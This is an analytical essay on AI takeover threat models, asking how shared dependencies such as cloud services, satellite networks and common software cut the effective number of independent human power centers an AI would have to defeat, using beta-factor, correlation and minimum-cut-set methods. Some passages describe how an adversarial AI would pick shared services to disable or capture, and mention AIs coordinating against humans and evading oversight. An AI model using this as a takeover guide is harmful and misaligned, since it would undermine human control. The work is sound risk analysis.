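# Shared infrastructure and the number of independent human power centers an AI would have to defeat

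## Centers of human power and the argument that shared dependencies reduce their number

A center of power is a body that can make decisions and enforce them against opposition. Examples include states, armed forces, large firms and self-governing populations. An AI that tried to take control from humanity would have to defeat a great many of them. But many of these bodies rely on the same electricity grids, satellite signals, undersea cables, cloud services, software and suppliers, so one failure could weaken several of them at once and reduce the protection their number seems to offer. How much protection remains depends largely on facts about engineering, trade and war, which people can check without first settling what future AI systems will be like.

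*The Digital Gorilla* (2026), a paper on how AI changes the distribution of power, sorts society's existing powers into people, the state and enterprises, each of which checks the others, and adds AI as a fourth. All three human groups contain centers of power. Brazil's federal government is one. A navy is another if its officers could keep fighting under their own command after losing contact with the capital. A large chipmaker or cloud company qualifies because it can direct a huge staff and refuse customers, including governments, though it relies on courts and police it doesn't control to settle serious disputes. A city with its own council, police and waterworks also qualifies. A few million people living in one region are not a center of power if they have no way to make a common decision and carry it out, however determined each person is.

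The nominal count distinguishes centers by who formally commands them and ignores whatever they share. *Polycentrism*, a short account of the theory of many-centered government, points out that every political system, even a dictatorship, has more centers than a phrase like "the government" suggests. The nominal count therefore rises as the counting gets finer. The theory goes back to Vincent Ostrom, Charles Tiebout and Robert Warren, who in 1961 described metropolitan areas with many formally independent centers of decision-making. In a passage that the governance scholar McGinnis quotes, they added that whether such centers really function independently "is an empirical question in particular cases". A list of some two hundred states therefore doesn't show how many of them function independently.

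### Disempowering a center without killing anyone

A center of power is disempowered when it can no longer decide and act effectively, whether or not its members survive. A country could come through a crisis without a single death and still lose almost all its power if its cabinet could not reach the ministries, its treasury could not pay the soldiers, and its generals could not authenticate their orders. Conversely, an army can lose a large share of its soldiers and still hold its ground if its chain of command works.

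In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (2025), the philosopher Adam Bales distinguishes three conditions that the word "disempowerment" can cover. Under domination, AI systems hold illegitimate power over people. Under incapacitation, people lose the capacity to build flourishing lives. Under disenfranchisement, humanity loses its influence over the decisions that shape civilization. Humanity could be largely disenfranchised without being incapacitated at all, as in a future Bales describes where people keep most of Earth's resources and live well while AI systems run the rest of the galaxy. The loss of centers of power bears most directly on disenfranchisement, because people shape civilization mainly through bodies that can make decisions and enforce them.

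Duration matters as well. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) distinguishes human extinction, irreversible collapse of civilization and permanent disempowerment. Its definition of permanent disempowerment excludes finite interruptions of control and ordinary dependence on machines. By this standard, a bad month in Veldany would be part of an existential catastrophe only if humanity lost every realistic means of regaining its influence.

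### Why anyone counts centers

An AI that overcame one government would still face the rest, which would by then be warned and perhaps allied. To prevail, it would need something close to a decisive strategic advantage, which *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) defines as the ability to secure one's preferred outcomes across all levers of power and to sustain that position indefinitely. Nuclear weapons are the most obvious obstacle, because each nuclear-armed state commands its own. Some analysts worry that advanced AI could neutralize these deterrents, for instance by making leak-proof missile defense possible. The political scientist James Fearon argues that countermeasures could thwart such efforts and that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome them. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) report both views and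 doubt that anyone can settle the matter beforehand, comparing people who speculate about it to gorillas pondering how humans might defeat them.

Holden Karnofsky, who writes the blog Cold Takes, argued in 2022 that AIs might win even against many human opponents. By "defeat", his essay *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* means killing, enslaving or forcibly containing everyone. He considers only whether AIs would win if they attacked, not why they would attack. He thinks they could win without being much cleverer than people, because training a system takes far more computing than running it. If training a human-level AI takes 10^30 operations and running one copy takes 10^14 operations per second, the computing used for training could run one copy for 10^16 seconds, or about 300 million years. Whoever trained the system could therefore use the same amount of computing to run roughly 300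 million copies for a year each. That is more than 100 times the active and reserve strength of the US armed forces, and 5 to 10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could then earn money to rent more hardware and research how to use it more efficiently, so their numbers would grow.

Karnofsky chose these figures for illustration, assuming a system that arrives around 2036. The argument still holds if they are well off, because an estimate ten times too high would still leave 30 million tireless and highly skilled workers. He concedes that humans could make things harder for the AIs by trying to switch off the servers, but he expects a population of that size to find a way around this. That expectation is much more speculative than the arithmetic.

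Karnofsky also considers the objection that if many companies and governments have AI, the balance of power would protect everyone because no single actor could bring down civilization. He finds this a reasonable answer to many horror stories about military technology. He thinks it fails if the AIs have goals different from humans' and are willing to coordinate with each other, because the systems each government was counting on would then be working against humans. The important comparison would then be between the total number and resources of AIs and those of humans.

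Much depends on that coordination, which Karnofsky assumes for the sake of argument. Bales considers a world in which several AI systems compete and none has a decisive advantage. Humans might then ally with some of them against others, and an AI that used force would risk retaliation, so it might do better by trading. But the AIs in such a world may be less varied than their owners. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) predicts that, if current trends continue, many agents will run on a small number of similar underlying models and so share failures and security weaknesses. If fifty governments' AI defenders all derive from two models, those governments may have something closer to two independent defenders than fifty. This doesn't show that AIs would conspire, but it makes a balance of power among them less reliable.

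Karnofsky's argument compares the combined power of AIs with the combined power of human institutions. If AIs did outmatch all human institutions together, the number of institutions would hardly matter. The number matters most if an AI could defeat some centers but not all of them one after another. The outcome then depends heavily on whether the defeat of one center would also bring down others.

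Current systems appear to fall short of that range. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) cites the 2026 International AI Safety Report's judgment that today's systems cannot cause humanity to lose control. AI would first have to get much better at long-term planning, hiding its actions and evading oversight, gaining access to real-world systems, and resisting shutdown. The September article also mentions recent cases of AI agents acting autonomously and maliciously, resembling the rogue agents people fear.

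### Dispersal protects survival better than it protects control

Another reason to doubt that AI could defeat humanity is that people are adaptable, number in the billions and live all over the world. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at the American research organization RAND, describes setting out with an engineer and a mathematician to test the hypothesis that, for that reason, nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. They looked at nuclear war, pandemics and climate change, and like Karnofsky, they left aside whether an AI would try to wipe people out.

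The hypothesis held up well for nuclear war. Even if an AI launched all of the 12,000-plus warheads that nine countries hold, some people would most likely survive. The team thought the same of ordinary climate change. But it judged pandemics a plausible extinction threat, though communities that isolated themselves would be the main obstacle. It also found that industrial gases much more potent than carbon dioxide could in principle leave nowhere habitable. It concluded that extinction would be very hard to bring about but still possible. An AI would need to have extinction as an objective, control the key physical systems, persuade people to help while hiding what it was doing, and keep going without human support.

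The study considered only extinction and deliberately excluded global catastrophe and the collapse of societies, so its findings are much less reassuring about centers of power than about extinction. Vermeer notes that a pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and that a few thousand could eventually revive the species. At that death rate, a country of 50 million would have about 5,000 people left, too few to staff its ministries, let alone its air force, and hardly any state would exist except in name.

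Dispersal does more to prevent extinction than to help people contest control. Extinction requires killing everyone, so survivors in a single isolated valley are enough to prevent it. To contest control, people have to act together. They must agree on a plan, pass orders, move fuel and ammunition, and pay those who do the work, which isolated groups cannot do together, however many of them there are.

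The means of contesting control are also concentrated in far fewer places than people are. Nine countries have all the nuclear warheads. The United States and China control about 90% of the computing power used to develop and run frontier AI, according to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), and almost every other state accesses such AI through programming interfaces and cloud services. The communities that depend least on shared infrastructure also tend to have the least force. Poorly equipped insurgents have sometimes outlasted strong armies, but an insurgency needs an organization as well as a hiding place.

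Humanity might survive an AI's first attack and still be wiped out later. In a LessWrong discussion of *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*, a reply to the RAND study, one participant argues that loss of control would come first and would make extinction easier, because an AI already in power would be in no hurry. This argument concerns what an AI could do after winning, and gives no reason to think it would win. It does suggest that even readers who care only about extinction have reason to consider whether humans could contest an AI's control.

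### The argument in four premises

Power is more concentrated than population, then, and the bodies that hold it may be less separate than they look. The argument that shared dependencies reduce their number runs as follows:

1. Many centers share certain dependencies.
2. One actor could disable or capture a shared dependency for all its users at about the same time.
3. Losing the dependency would incapacitate a center for long enough to matter.
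4. The AI could survive the loss itself, or would not need to cause one.

Therefore, an AI would need fewer separate victories than the nominal count suggests.

The argument compares how many victories an AI would need with and without shared dependencies. It does not predict that the AI would win. Suppose there are eight states, and five of them command their forces through one satellite network. If all four premises hold for those five, the AI needs four victories instead of eight: one over the network and three over the remaining states. If two of the five have radios that work nearly as well, the AI must defeat those two separately and needs six victories. In real cases, losing a service may weaken a center without defeating it. The effective number of independent centers accounts for such partial losses.

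Premise 1 has some support. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) observes that organizations across the internet already rely on the same code and a handful of security providers. AI could make their systems more alike by writing most of the software, although developers might reduce this problem by instructing it to vary what it writes.

Premise 2 is harder to establish, since an actor has to reach all the users of a service at nearly the same time. If the failures came one by one over several weeks, the later victims could disconnect or prepare. The word "capture" also matters, because *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) notes that a cyberattack, unlike other kinds of warfare, can give the attacker control of a country's military power as well as disable it.

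Premise 3 is the easiest to overstate. Sienicki and Sienicki stress that global disruption does not imply the collapse of civilization, and disrupting a single center likewise does not imply that it has lost its power. A ministry still has its power after losing email for an afternoon, though a government that cannot pay or direct anyone for three months may well have lost it.

Premise 4 concerns the AI's own dependence on chips, electricity and data centers that people maintain. An AI that brought down a power grid might switch itself off. The fourth item on the RAND team's list, the ability to carry on without human support, is hard to achieve. Capturing a service instead of shutting it down would avoid this problem, because the service would keep running, but the AI would then have to stop the people who operate it from taking it back.

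Premises 1 and 2 need testing separately for each infrastructure, because a cloud region, a power grid and a chip factory have different users and fail in different ways. The next step is to test premise 3 by asking how long a center stays incapacitated after it loses a service. The last step is to test premise 4 by asking whether an AI could do without the same service, or take over the service while it is still running.

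## What makes a dependency common-mode

A common-mode dependency is something that several centers of power rely on and whose failure or capture would impair all of them. Most things that centers share don't meet this definition. Two armies that buy the same brand of boots, for example, will not lose them all at the same time. The idea comes from reliability engineering. Nuclear engineers install several copies of a safety device so that one can fail harmlessly, and then have to ask what could disable every copy together.

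### Causes and coupling factors

*An Application of a Modified Beta Factor Method* (Shorthill, Bao and colleagues, 2022) defines a common-cause failure as two or more failures that result from a shared cause and a coupling factor. The cause is the condition that makes a component fail, and the coupling factor is what lets that condition reach several components. If a flood ruins three backup pumps that a power station keeps in one basement, the flood is the cause and the shared basement is the coupling factor. A fourth pump on the roof would survive the flood, but it would fail with the others if the same crew had fitted all four with the wrong seal.

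Coupling factors include location, maintenance, design, manufacturer and installation. Engineers call a set of components that share a coupling factor a common-cause group. The NRC, the US nuclear regulator, describes the members of such a group as having a high potential to fail together, which does not mean that they will. Centers of power can likewise belong to a common-cause group for decades without failing together.

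One component can belong to several groups. Suppose three states, Orland, Tavis and Merrow, run the same tax software, and Orland and Tavis run it in the same data center. A flaw in the software could stop tax collection in all three states, while a fire at the data center would stop it in only two. The three states therefore have one independent tax system between them if the threat is a flaw and two if it is a fire, a difference that a single figure for their independence would hide.

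A software flaw does nothing until something triggers it. Shorthill and colleagues point out that identical copies fail together only if the trigger reaches them all, and that differences in inputs or maintenance may prevent it from reaching some of them. A long record without joint failures is therefore weak evidence of independence, since the trigger may not have occurred yet.

Sharing a network can make simultaneous failures much more likely without making failures more frequent. Suppose ten governments each lose their communications on one day in a hundred. An average of 0.1 governments are cut off per day whether they use ten networks or one, because, as Sienicki and Sienicki note, expected losses add up the same way whether or not the losses are independent. But the chance that all ten are cut off on the same day is one in 10^20 with fully independent networks and one in a hundred with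 a shared one. Even if the shared network were better run, so that each government lost service less often, a failure would still cut off all ten at once.

### Cascades, single points of failure and chokepoints

Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish a cascade, in which a failure spreads from one system to the next, from common-mode failure, in which services fail under similar conditions because they have the same weakness. Either could disable ten ministries in one afternoon, so failing together doesn't show which one happened. Operators can often stop a cascade by disconnecting healthy systems from the failing one, but disconnecting two ministries from each other doesn't help if both run the same faulty software, because the fault never passed between them.

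One event can be both a cascade and a common-mode failure. TecnoAndroid's *Blackout negli USA* (2026) reports that in Microsoft's outage of November 2026, the first servers to fail shifted their traffic onto others, which then failed too. This was a cascade inside Microsoft, but a common-mode failure for the hospitals and governments that lost their email, since none of them had brought down any other. A disruption can also worsen another that it didn't cause, as when a telephone outage slows repairs to storm-damaged power lines.

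A single point of failure is a component whose loss is enough to stop a system. If Merrow's army has only one radio mast, the mast is a single point of failure, but only for Merrow. It would be a common-mode dependency if the army of Tavis used it too. A common-mode dependency need not be a single point, though. A flaw in a popular operating system, for example, exists in millions of separate machines, and destroying any one of them would hardly matter.

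A chokepoint is something its controller can close at will, such as a strait or a factory that makes a part nobody else can make. The controller can often choose whom to cut off, and may weaken one state while leaving its rivals untouched. Common-mode failures are less selective and need no controller, as with the flood in the basement. Some facilities are both chokepoints and common-mode dependencies. A company that can refuse service to one government can usually refuse it to all of them, and so could an AI that had captured the company's systems.

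Centers can also behave alike without sharing any part. If twenty central banks raise interest rates in the same week because inflation has risen everywhere, an AI could not gain control of all twenty by capturing one component. But if all twenty based their decisions on copies of one forecasting model, that model would be a shared part, and an error in it could mislead every bank at once. Sienicki and Sienicki observe that widespread reliance on similar systems can produce correlated decisions as well as shared vulnerabilities.

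### Four types of interdependence

Much writing on infrastructure uses a classification from Rinaldi, Peerenboom and Kelly (2001), in *Identifying, understanding, and analyzing critical infrastructure interdependencies*, which cites the 1998 failure of the Galaxy 4 communications satellite as an example of one infrastructure's troubles affecting others. It has four types:

- **Physical:** each infrastructure depends on the material output of the other, in the wording that Fraunhofer's *Physical Dependency* reproduces. A power station may run on coal that arrives by a railway, which in turn runs on the station's electricity.
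- **Cyber:** an infrastructure depends on information that reaches it through an information network, as a grid does on control signals.
- **Geographic:** infrastructures are close enough together for one local event to disturb them all.
- **Logical:** infrastructures affect each other in some other way, usually through human decisions.

This classification describes how infrastructures affect one another, not how many users a single cause can reach. Only the geographic type is common-mode by definition. A substation and a telephone exchange on the same riverbank can flood together even if neither uses the other's services. A physical or cyber link becomes common-mode when several centers draw on the same source. The dependence can also run one way, as when a ministry needs a cloud company that would lose little without the ministry's business.

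The logical type is the hardest to assess. Petit and Lewis (2016), in *Incorporating Logical Dependencies and Interdependencies into Infrastructure Analyses*, complain that it has become a catch-all for "human factors" and that analysts rarely include it. For centers of power, this is a serious omission. If a financial regulator can order every bank in a country to stop making payments, the banks share a dependency on its authority even if their computers have nothing in common. Someone who could issue convincing orders in the regulator's name could stop payments at all of them.

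### Shared instances, shared designs and shared sources of supply

Sharing takes three main forms, and each needs a different remedy.

A shared instance is one running system or facility that many centers use. If two clinics keep their appointments on the same booking website, neither knows who is coming in when the site goes down. With a shared design, each center has its own copy of the same product. Two neighbors who own the same model of car may both have the same faulty brakes, even though the cars aren't connected. A shared source of supply is harder to see because the systems that depend on it can be different and far apart. Two bakeries with different ovens and recipes will both run short if they buy flour from the same mill and it stops deliveries.

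Floods in Thailand in 2011 hit a factory that made a quarter of the world's sliders, a component of hard disk drives, and the price of hard drives doubled. Competing computer makers all had to pay more because they shared this source of supply, even though they had no direct connection to the factory.

| Form of sharing | A second site | A different product | A second supplier or a stockpile |
|---|---|---|---|
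| Shared instance | Helps, if it can run without the first | Helps only if it runs somewhere else | Does little while the service is down |
| Shared design | Does nothing, because the copy has the same flaw | Helps, if it was developed separately | Does nothing if the new stock is the same product |
| Shared source of supply | Does nothing, because it needs the same parts | Helps only if it needs different parts | Helps, though a stockpile runs out |

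A dependency can take all three forms at once. A government that moves half its records to a second cloud region has protected itself against a fire in the first. If both regions run the same software, a flaw in it could still stop both, and if both use chips from one factory, neither can expand or replace its machines when the factory closes. Governments and firms that advertise a backup site have usually dealt only with the shared instance.

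### Five outages in four weeks

Between 20 October and 17 November 2026, outages struck Google Cloud in London, Microsoft 365, US air traffic control, JPMorgan Chase and Apple. Many people concluded that something must connect them. Financial Express' *America’s week of cascading tech outages & blackout rumours* reports that the US senator Josh Hawley said that if this was "all a coincidence", it was the greatest "in the history of the world", while the Secretary of State, Marco Rubio, said there was "zero evidence" of a link. The New Indian Express' *Who's minding the tolling bells?* found it notable that so many outages came so close together, as if determined minds were working in sync.

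The reported causes have little in common. The Google failure began with a power problem at one London data center, according to CityNews' *The Outage Flu of 2026* (2026). Microsoft traced its outage to a software defect that had gone unnoticed in its gateway servers since July. The air traffic failure began when a new router at a radio site in Arkansas sent too many connection signals and overloaded the network, as Hindustan Times' *Behind the week of US tech outages* explains. JPMorgan Chase blamed a software bug in an on-premises hardware system, and Apple blamed an internal update, according to NDTV Profit's *Six Days, Four Major Outages*.

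A common cause would need a coupling factor, and these accounts don't contain one. The faults lay in five different organizations' equipment, and the internet connecting them doesn't appear to have been failing either. Kehoe, in *Microsoft Outage Exposes Concentration Risks in Digital Infrastructure*, reports measurements by Ookla, the company behind the outage-reporting site Downdetector, showing that the time signals took to reach major content networks did not change even during the worst of the Microsoft outage. The explanations come from the organizations that failed, which may prefer some explanations to others, and a later inquiry could still find that two of them used the same faulty part. Until one does, the best reading is that the five failures were separate.

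Some of the apparent evidence of a link came from users' complaints. During the Microsoft outage, complaints about Google's Gmail rose to more than 40 times their normal level, probably because messages to Outlook users bounced and the senders blamed their own email. Four days later, customers of several banks other than Chase reported problems, but NDTV Profit reports that they were affected only when dealing with Chase. Workday, which runs payroll and personnel software, went down the day after Microsoft did, and people suspected a connection. Hindustan Times reports that Workday had closed its own service after a test of its disaster recovery site went wrong. An analyst who counted joint failures from complaints would have greatly overestimated how much infrastructure was shared and underestimated the number of independent centers.

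The cluster could have been chance, because large outages are common enough that some will fall close together. A tracker cited in Financial Express' *Microsoft, AWS, Google Cloud* (2026) recorded 18 major outages at four cloud and network companies between January and 10 November. At that rate, those four companies would average one or two every four weeks, not counting outages at banks, airlines and government agencies. In MeriTalk's *CISA Official* (2026), an official at CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, compares the busiest week with the previous 52 and says that outages were up "a little bit" but not significantly.

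Other measures make November look much more unusual. TechRadar's *Yes, it's been the worst week of major outages for 13 years* (2026) cites an analysis by the researcher Rohit Krishnan that found this was probably the worst run of outages since August 2013. The consultancy Anderson Economic Group called November the second-costliest month of the century for such disruptions, according to CBS News' *Epic tech fails now do more economic harm than many natural disasters* (2026). The group put the cost of the Microsoft outage alone at about $7 billion. These findings are compatible with CISA's, because a month can be very costly without having many more failures than usual. Some run of outages also has to be the worst in thirteen years, and people look for a hidden cause only when it happens. An unusual cluster is a good reason to look for a shared part, but the timing cannot show that there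 is one.

The common-mode failures in this period each occurred within a single outage. The Revolut and Lloyds banking apps and court video systems failed together because they all relied on the same Google facility in London. Those users had a shared instance, a known cause and a clear path between the two. Google's customers in London and JPMorgan's customers in the United States had only the timing of their outages in common.

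Pressure to install software updates quickly may also have contributed. Gunter Ollmann of the security company Cobalt told TechRadar that AI now finds software flaws so quickly that security teams can no longer take their time testing updates before installing them. If he is right, companies may be breaking their own systems more often. That would cause more outages, and so more that overlap by chance, without making any two companies fail at the same hour. The pressure would produce a common-mode failure only if many companies rushed to install the same faulty update.

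## How to calculate the effective number of independent centers

When centers share a part, several could fall together, and the effective number measures how much protection they lose as a result. It is the number of fully independent centers that would be as hard to defeat as the actual ones. For example, if nine states are only as hard to defeat as two unconnected states would be, their effective number is two.

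The best way to calculate the effective number of independent centers depends on the threat. The beta-factor model fits a threat that reaches every center and succeeds or fails partly by chance. The correlation formula describes how much total losses vary around their average. For an adversary that studies the centers and picks its targets, the useful figure is the size of the minimum cut set, the smallest set of losses that disables every center. Neither of the other two methods fits that case.

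### The beta-factor model

Suppose an AI tries once to defeat each of N centers, and each attempt succeeds with probability q. Part of that probability comes from weaknesses specific to that center, such as a disloyal general. The rest comes from a cause that would defeat all N at once, such as a flaw in software they all run. The beta factor, β, is the share of q that comes from the common cause. NRC's *Risk Assessment of Operational Events* (2025), a handbook for analysts of nuclear plants, splits a component's failure probability the same way, into an independent part, (1−β)q, and a common part, βq.

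All N centers fall if the common cause occurs, or if every one of them happens to fall for its own reasons. The chance of this is about

βq + ((1−β)q)^N

If there were n fully independent centers, the chance that all of them fell would be q^n. The effective number is the n that makes the two chances equal:

q^n = βq + ((1−β)q)^N

Suppose each of nine centers has a one in ten chance of falling (q = 0.1), and a tenth of that risk comes from a common cause that would bring down all nine (β = 0.1). The chance of losing all nine to the common cause is βq, or 0.01. The independent term, 0.09^9, is too small to matter, so the total chance is about one in a hundred. If the centers were fully independent, it would be 0.1^9, or one in a billion, so the common cause makes losing all nine about ten million times more likely. Two independent centers would also both fall one time in a hundred, so the effective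 number of independent centers is about two.

Adding more centers of the same kind barely raises the effective number. With 200 centers instead of nine, the independent term shrinks further, but βq stays at 0.01 and the effective number is still two. In this model, the effective number cannot exceed 1 + log β / log q, however many centers there are.

Now suppose the AI is much stronger, so that q = 0.5, while β is still 0.1. The chance of losing all nine centers is 0.05 + 0.45^9, or about 0.051. Since 0.5^4.3 is also about 0.051, the effective number is 4.3. It has more than doubled, even though the chance of losing all the centers has risen from 1% to 5%.

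This happens because the effective number measures protection in units of one independent center, and one center protects less against a stronger attacker. Each extra independent center makes total defeat ten times less likely when q is 0.1, but only halves the chance when q is 0.5. The effective number therefore depends on the attacker as well as the centers, and a higher number means more safety only when the attacker is the same. The table gives the effective number of nine centers, with the chance of losing all nine in brackets.

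| Chance of defeating one center | β = 0 | β = 0.01 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| q = 0.1 | 9 (one in a billion) | 3.0 (0.1%) | 2.0 (1%) | 1.3 (5%) |
| q = 0.5 | 9 (0.2%) | 7.2 (0.7%) | 4.3 (5%) | 2.0 (25%) |

The formula is an approximation because it ignores the possibility that a center would have fallen for both reasons. The error is negligible in the table but serious when q is close to 1. At q = 0.9 and β = 0.1, the formula gives nine centers an effective number of more than 13, although it cannot exceed nine. The exact chance that all N centers fall is βq + (1−βq)r^N, where r = (1−β)q/(1−βq), which gives an effective number of about 8.5.

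Lagos and Ávila (2026), in *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure*, put generic beta factors at roughly 1% to 10% for well-designed redundant equipment, and higher where components share their environment, design or maintenance. These figures describe machines and may be far off for governments. But even a β of about 1% would reduce the effective number of independent centers from nine to three against the weaker attacker.

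### Shared causes that reach only some centers

The beta-factor model assumes that every shared cause disables the whole group, but most shared causes in nuclear plants don't. *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists 405 common-cause events at US plants from 1997 to 2020, and only 69 count as complete failures.

The alpha-factor model allows for partial failures. Analysts count how many components each failure event struck in a group of m, and α_k is the fraction of events that struck exactly k. Suppose that in 100 events affecting three centers, 90 struck one center, eight struck two and two struck all three. Then α_1 = 0.90, α_2 = 0.08 and α_3 = 0.02.

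There are three ways to lose all three centers. Each can fall separately, one can fall alone while a shared cause takes the other two, or a single cause can take all three. The NRC adds up these possibilities, on the assumption that operators test the components at staggered times:

(α_1 q)^3 + (3/2)(α_1 q)(α_2 q) + α_3 q

The factor is 3/2 because any of the three centers could be the one that falls alone, while each center's risk of falling in a pair is split between its two possible partners. With q = 0.1, the terms are about 0.0007, 0.0011 and 0.0020. They sum to 0.0038, so the three centers are equivalent to 2.4 independent centers.

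An analyst using the beta-factor model might set β at 0.1, because a tenth of the events struck more than one center. That would put the chance of losing all three at 0.0107, nearly three times too high, and the effective number at 2.0. The model therefore tends to overstate the danger when many shared causes affect only some of the centers. It is still useful where data are scarce, so the NRC handbook keeps it as an option, even though nuclear plants now mostly use more detailed models. The alpha-factor model would need nine separate factors for nine centers, and large groups seldom have enough recorded failures to estimate them.

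Counting how often pairs of centers fail together isn't enough to calculate the effective number of independent centers. Lagos and Ávila compared six models of 30 components in which any two components were equally likely to fail together. With a pairwise beta factor of 50%, the average number of components lost in the first failure ranged from 1.94 to 15, depending on the model.

The average can also mislead. In the model with an average of 1.94, components usually fail one at a time, but about one failure in 31 destroys all 30. In the model with an average of 15, each shock has an even chance of destroying each component, so only about one shock in a billion destroys all 30. Pairs of components behave the same way in both models, so data on pairs can't distinguish them. Comparing the averages would make the second model seem the greater threat to the whole group, when the first is.

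### The correlation formula

Statisticians have a simpler formula for a related problem. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, observed that several dependent sources of information are together worth a smaller number of independent ones. If three newspapers copy one agency's report, a reader of all three has little more evidence than a reader of one. The usual formula for the smaller number is

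N / (1 + (N−1)ρ)

where ρ is the average correlation between pairs. A correlation of 0 means that, on average, one center's fall says nothing about another's, and 1 means that they always share the same fate. For nine centers with ρ = 0.25, the formula gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.25) = 3.

The effective number of centers cannot exceed 1/ρ, a limit that *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) derives for panels of AI judges. With ρ = 0.25, even 200 centers count for slightly less than four. In an example from *Odds Law* (2026), a thousand-member committee whose votes have a correlation of 0.1 has a vote share about as stable as that of ten independent voters.

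The formula measures that stability. *The Phases of Hierarchy* (2026) derives it from variance, a measure of how widely results scatter around their average. If v is the variance for one member, the average of N members has variance v(1 + (N−1)ρ)/N, and the average of n independent members has variance v/n. Setting the two equal and solving for n gives the formula. For centers of power, it shows how unpredictable the fraction lost would be. An insurer covering damage to many ministries would want to know this, since correlated losses make a very expensive year more likely.

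Someone worried about losing every center needs to know the chance that all of them fall. For example, nine centers might form three independent blocs of three, where the members of a bloc always fall together and each center has a one in ten chance of falling. Of the 36 possible pairs, nine lie inside a bloc and have a correlation of 1, while the other 27 have a correlation of 0. The average correlation is 0.25, so the formula gives an effective number of 3. This is exactly right here, because the chance of losing all nine centers is 0.1^3, or one in a thousand, the same as for three independent centers.

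Now suppose that with probability 0.25 all nine centers fall or survive together, and otherwise each falls or survives independently. Each center still has a one in ten chance of falling, the average correlation is still 0.25, and the formula still gives 3. But the chance of losing all nine is now about 0.25 × 0.1, or one in forty. That is 25 times as high as with the blocs, and the q^n definition gives an effective number of only 1.6.

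*Correlation and Dependence in Risk Management* (2002) warns of this kind of mistake in finance and traces several common fallacies to the assumption that risks behave as they would under the normal distribution and its close relatives, for which correlation is a natural measure of dependence. The fall of a government doesn't fit that assumption, because it either happens or doesn't, and the case that matters most is the rarest one.

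The two approaches roughly agree in some real data. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine AI models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences were related, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.391, which gives 2.18 effective judges. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, while nine independent judges would be expected to all be wrong on fewer than one. Since each model was wrong about a third of the time, this joint failure rate gives an effective number of about 2.6 under the q^n definition. Kohli's joint failures had to be counted to show that the two figures were close, and no such counts exist for centers of power.

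### The minimum cut set

An AI that could choose its targets would look for the easiest combination of victories rather than wait for a shared cause of failure to occur by chance. Engineers have a method for finding such combinations, although they developed it for equipment that fails by accident. In the *Fault Tree Handbook*, Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues (1981) define a minimal cut set as a smallest combination of component failures that causes the undesired event, where "smallest" means that every failure in the combination is necessary.

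Their simplest example is a reactor that gets its water from two pumps through one valve. The water stops if the valve closes or if both pumps fail. The valve is therefore a minimal cut set by itself, and the two pumps together are another. The minimum cut set is the one with the fewest members, in this case the valve. An adversary who found all three parts equally hard to disable would attack only the valve.

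The same reasoning works for centers of power. Take six invented centers, A to F, and three shared services, X, Y and Z.

| Center | Can function as long as it has | Falls if the AI defeats |
|---|---|---|
| A | X | A or X |
| B | X | B or X |
| C | X or Y | C, or both X and Y |
| D | X or Z | D, or both X and Z |
| E | Z | E or Z |
| F | No shared service needed | F |

In the notation of fault trees, a plus sign means "or" and letters side by side mean "and". The AI defeats all six centers if

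(A + X)(B + X)(C + XY)(D + XZ)(E + Z)F

If we multiply this out and drop combinations that contain unnecessary victories, the two smallest that remain are XYZF and XZCF, each with four victories. Defeating X brings down A and B, and defeating Z then brings down D and E. The AI must still defeat F and either C itself or its remaining service, Y. Three victories are not enough, because F, C and E each require a different victory, and none of those helps bring down A. The six centers therefore have an effective number of four, provided that each victory is equally hard.

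If B had a fallback that didn't depend on X, Y or Z, such as its own radio network, losing X would no longer defeat it. The AI would need a separate victory over B or its radios, so the total would rise to five. Giving C the same fallback wouldn't raise the total, because the AI already needs a separate victory to defeat C and could still get one by attacking C directly. If A and B both bought fallbacks from the same provider, the total would be five instead of six, because a single victory over the provider would remove both fallbacks.

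Counting victories assumes that a shared service is no harder to defeat than a center. Suppose the AI has a one in ten chance against each center and each service, and that the outcomes are independent. Its chance of winning all four victories is one in ten thousand, compared with one in a million for six separate centers. If the AI had less than a one in a thousand chance against X, it would do better to leave X alone and fight the three centers that use it, and the effective number would be six again. In this example, a shared service makes the AI's task easier unless the service is at least a hundred times harder to defeat than any one center. A service with excellent security might meet that standard against some attackers, but one that is only somewhat more secure than its users would not.

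The result is only as accurate as the map of who depends on what. An overlooked dependency makes the count too high, and an overlooked fallback makes it too low. A center with enough endurance might also outlast the loss of a service that the table lists as necessary.

### Attackers who need only most of the centers

An AI might only have to defeat most of the centers, if the rest were too weak to resist it or to help the others recover.

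In the example of the six centers, suppose the AI has to defeat only four. Without sharing, it would need four victories. With sharing, it needs only two, because defeating X and Z brings down A, B, D and E. Sharing therefore halves the number of victories, whereas it reduced the number needed for all six centers by only a third. C and F, the hardest centers to reach, add nothing to the defense if the AI can ignore them. If B had its own radios, the AI would need three victories instead of two.

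In the beta-factor model, by contrast, an AI gains little from needing to defeat only a majority of the centers, because the shared cause strikes all of them at once. If the nine centers with q = 0.1 are fully independent, the chance of losing at least five is about one in 1,100, compared with one in a billion for all nine. With β = 0.1, the chance of losing at least five is about 1.05%, hardly more than the 1% chance of losing all nine.

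Sharing can slightly help the centers against the stronger attacker. With q = 0.5 and full independence, the AI defeats a majority exactly half the time. With β = 0.1, it does so about 46% of the time, because more of its successes fall on the same occasions. *The Phases of Hierarchy* makes a related point about voting: the benefit of a larger group depends on how often the count crosses the majority threshold, which the correlation formula doesn't give. Anyone who quotes an effective number should therefore say how many centers the attacker has to defeat.

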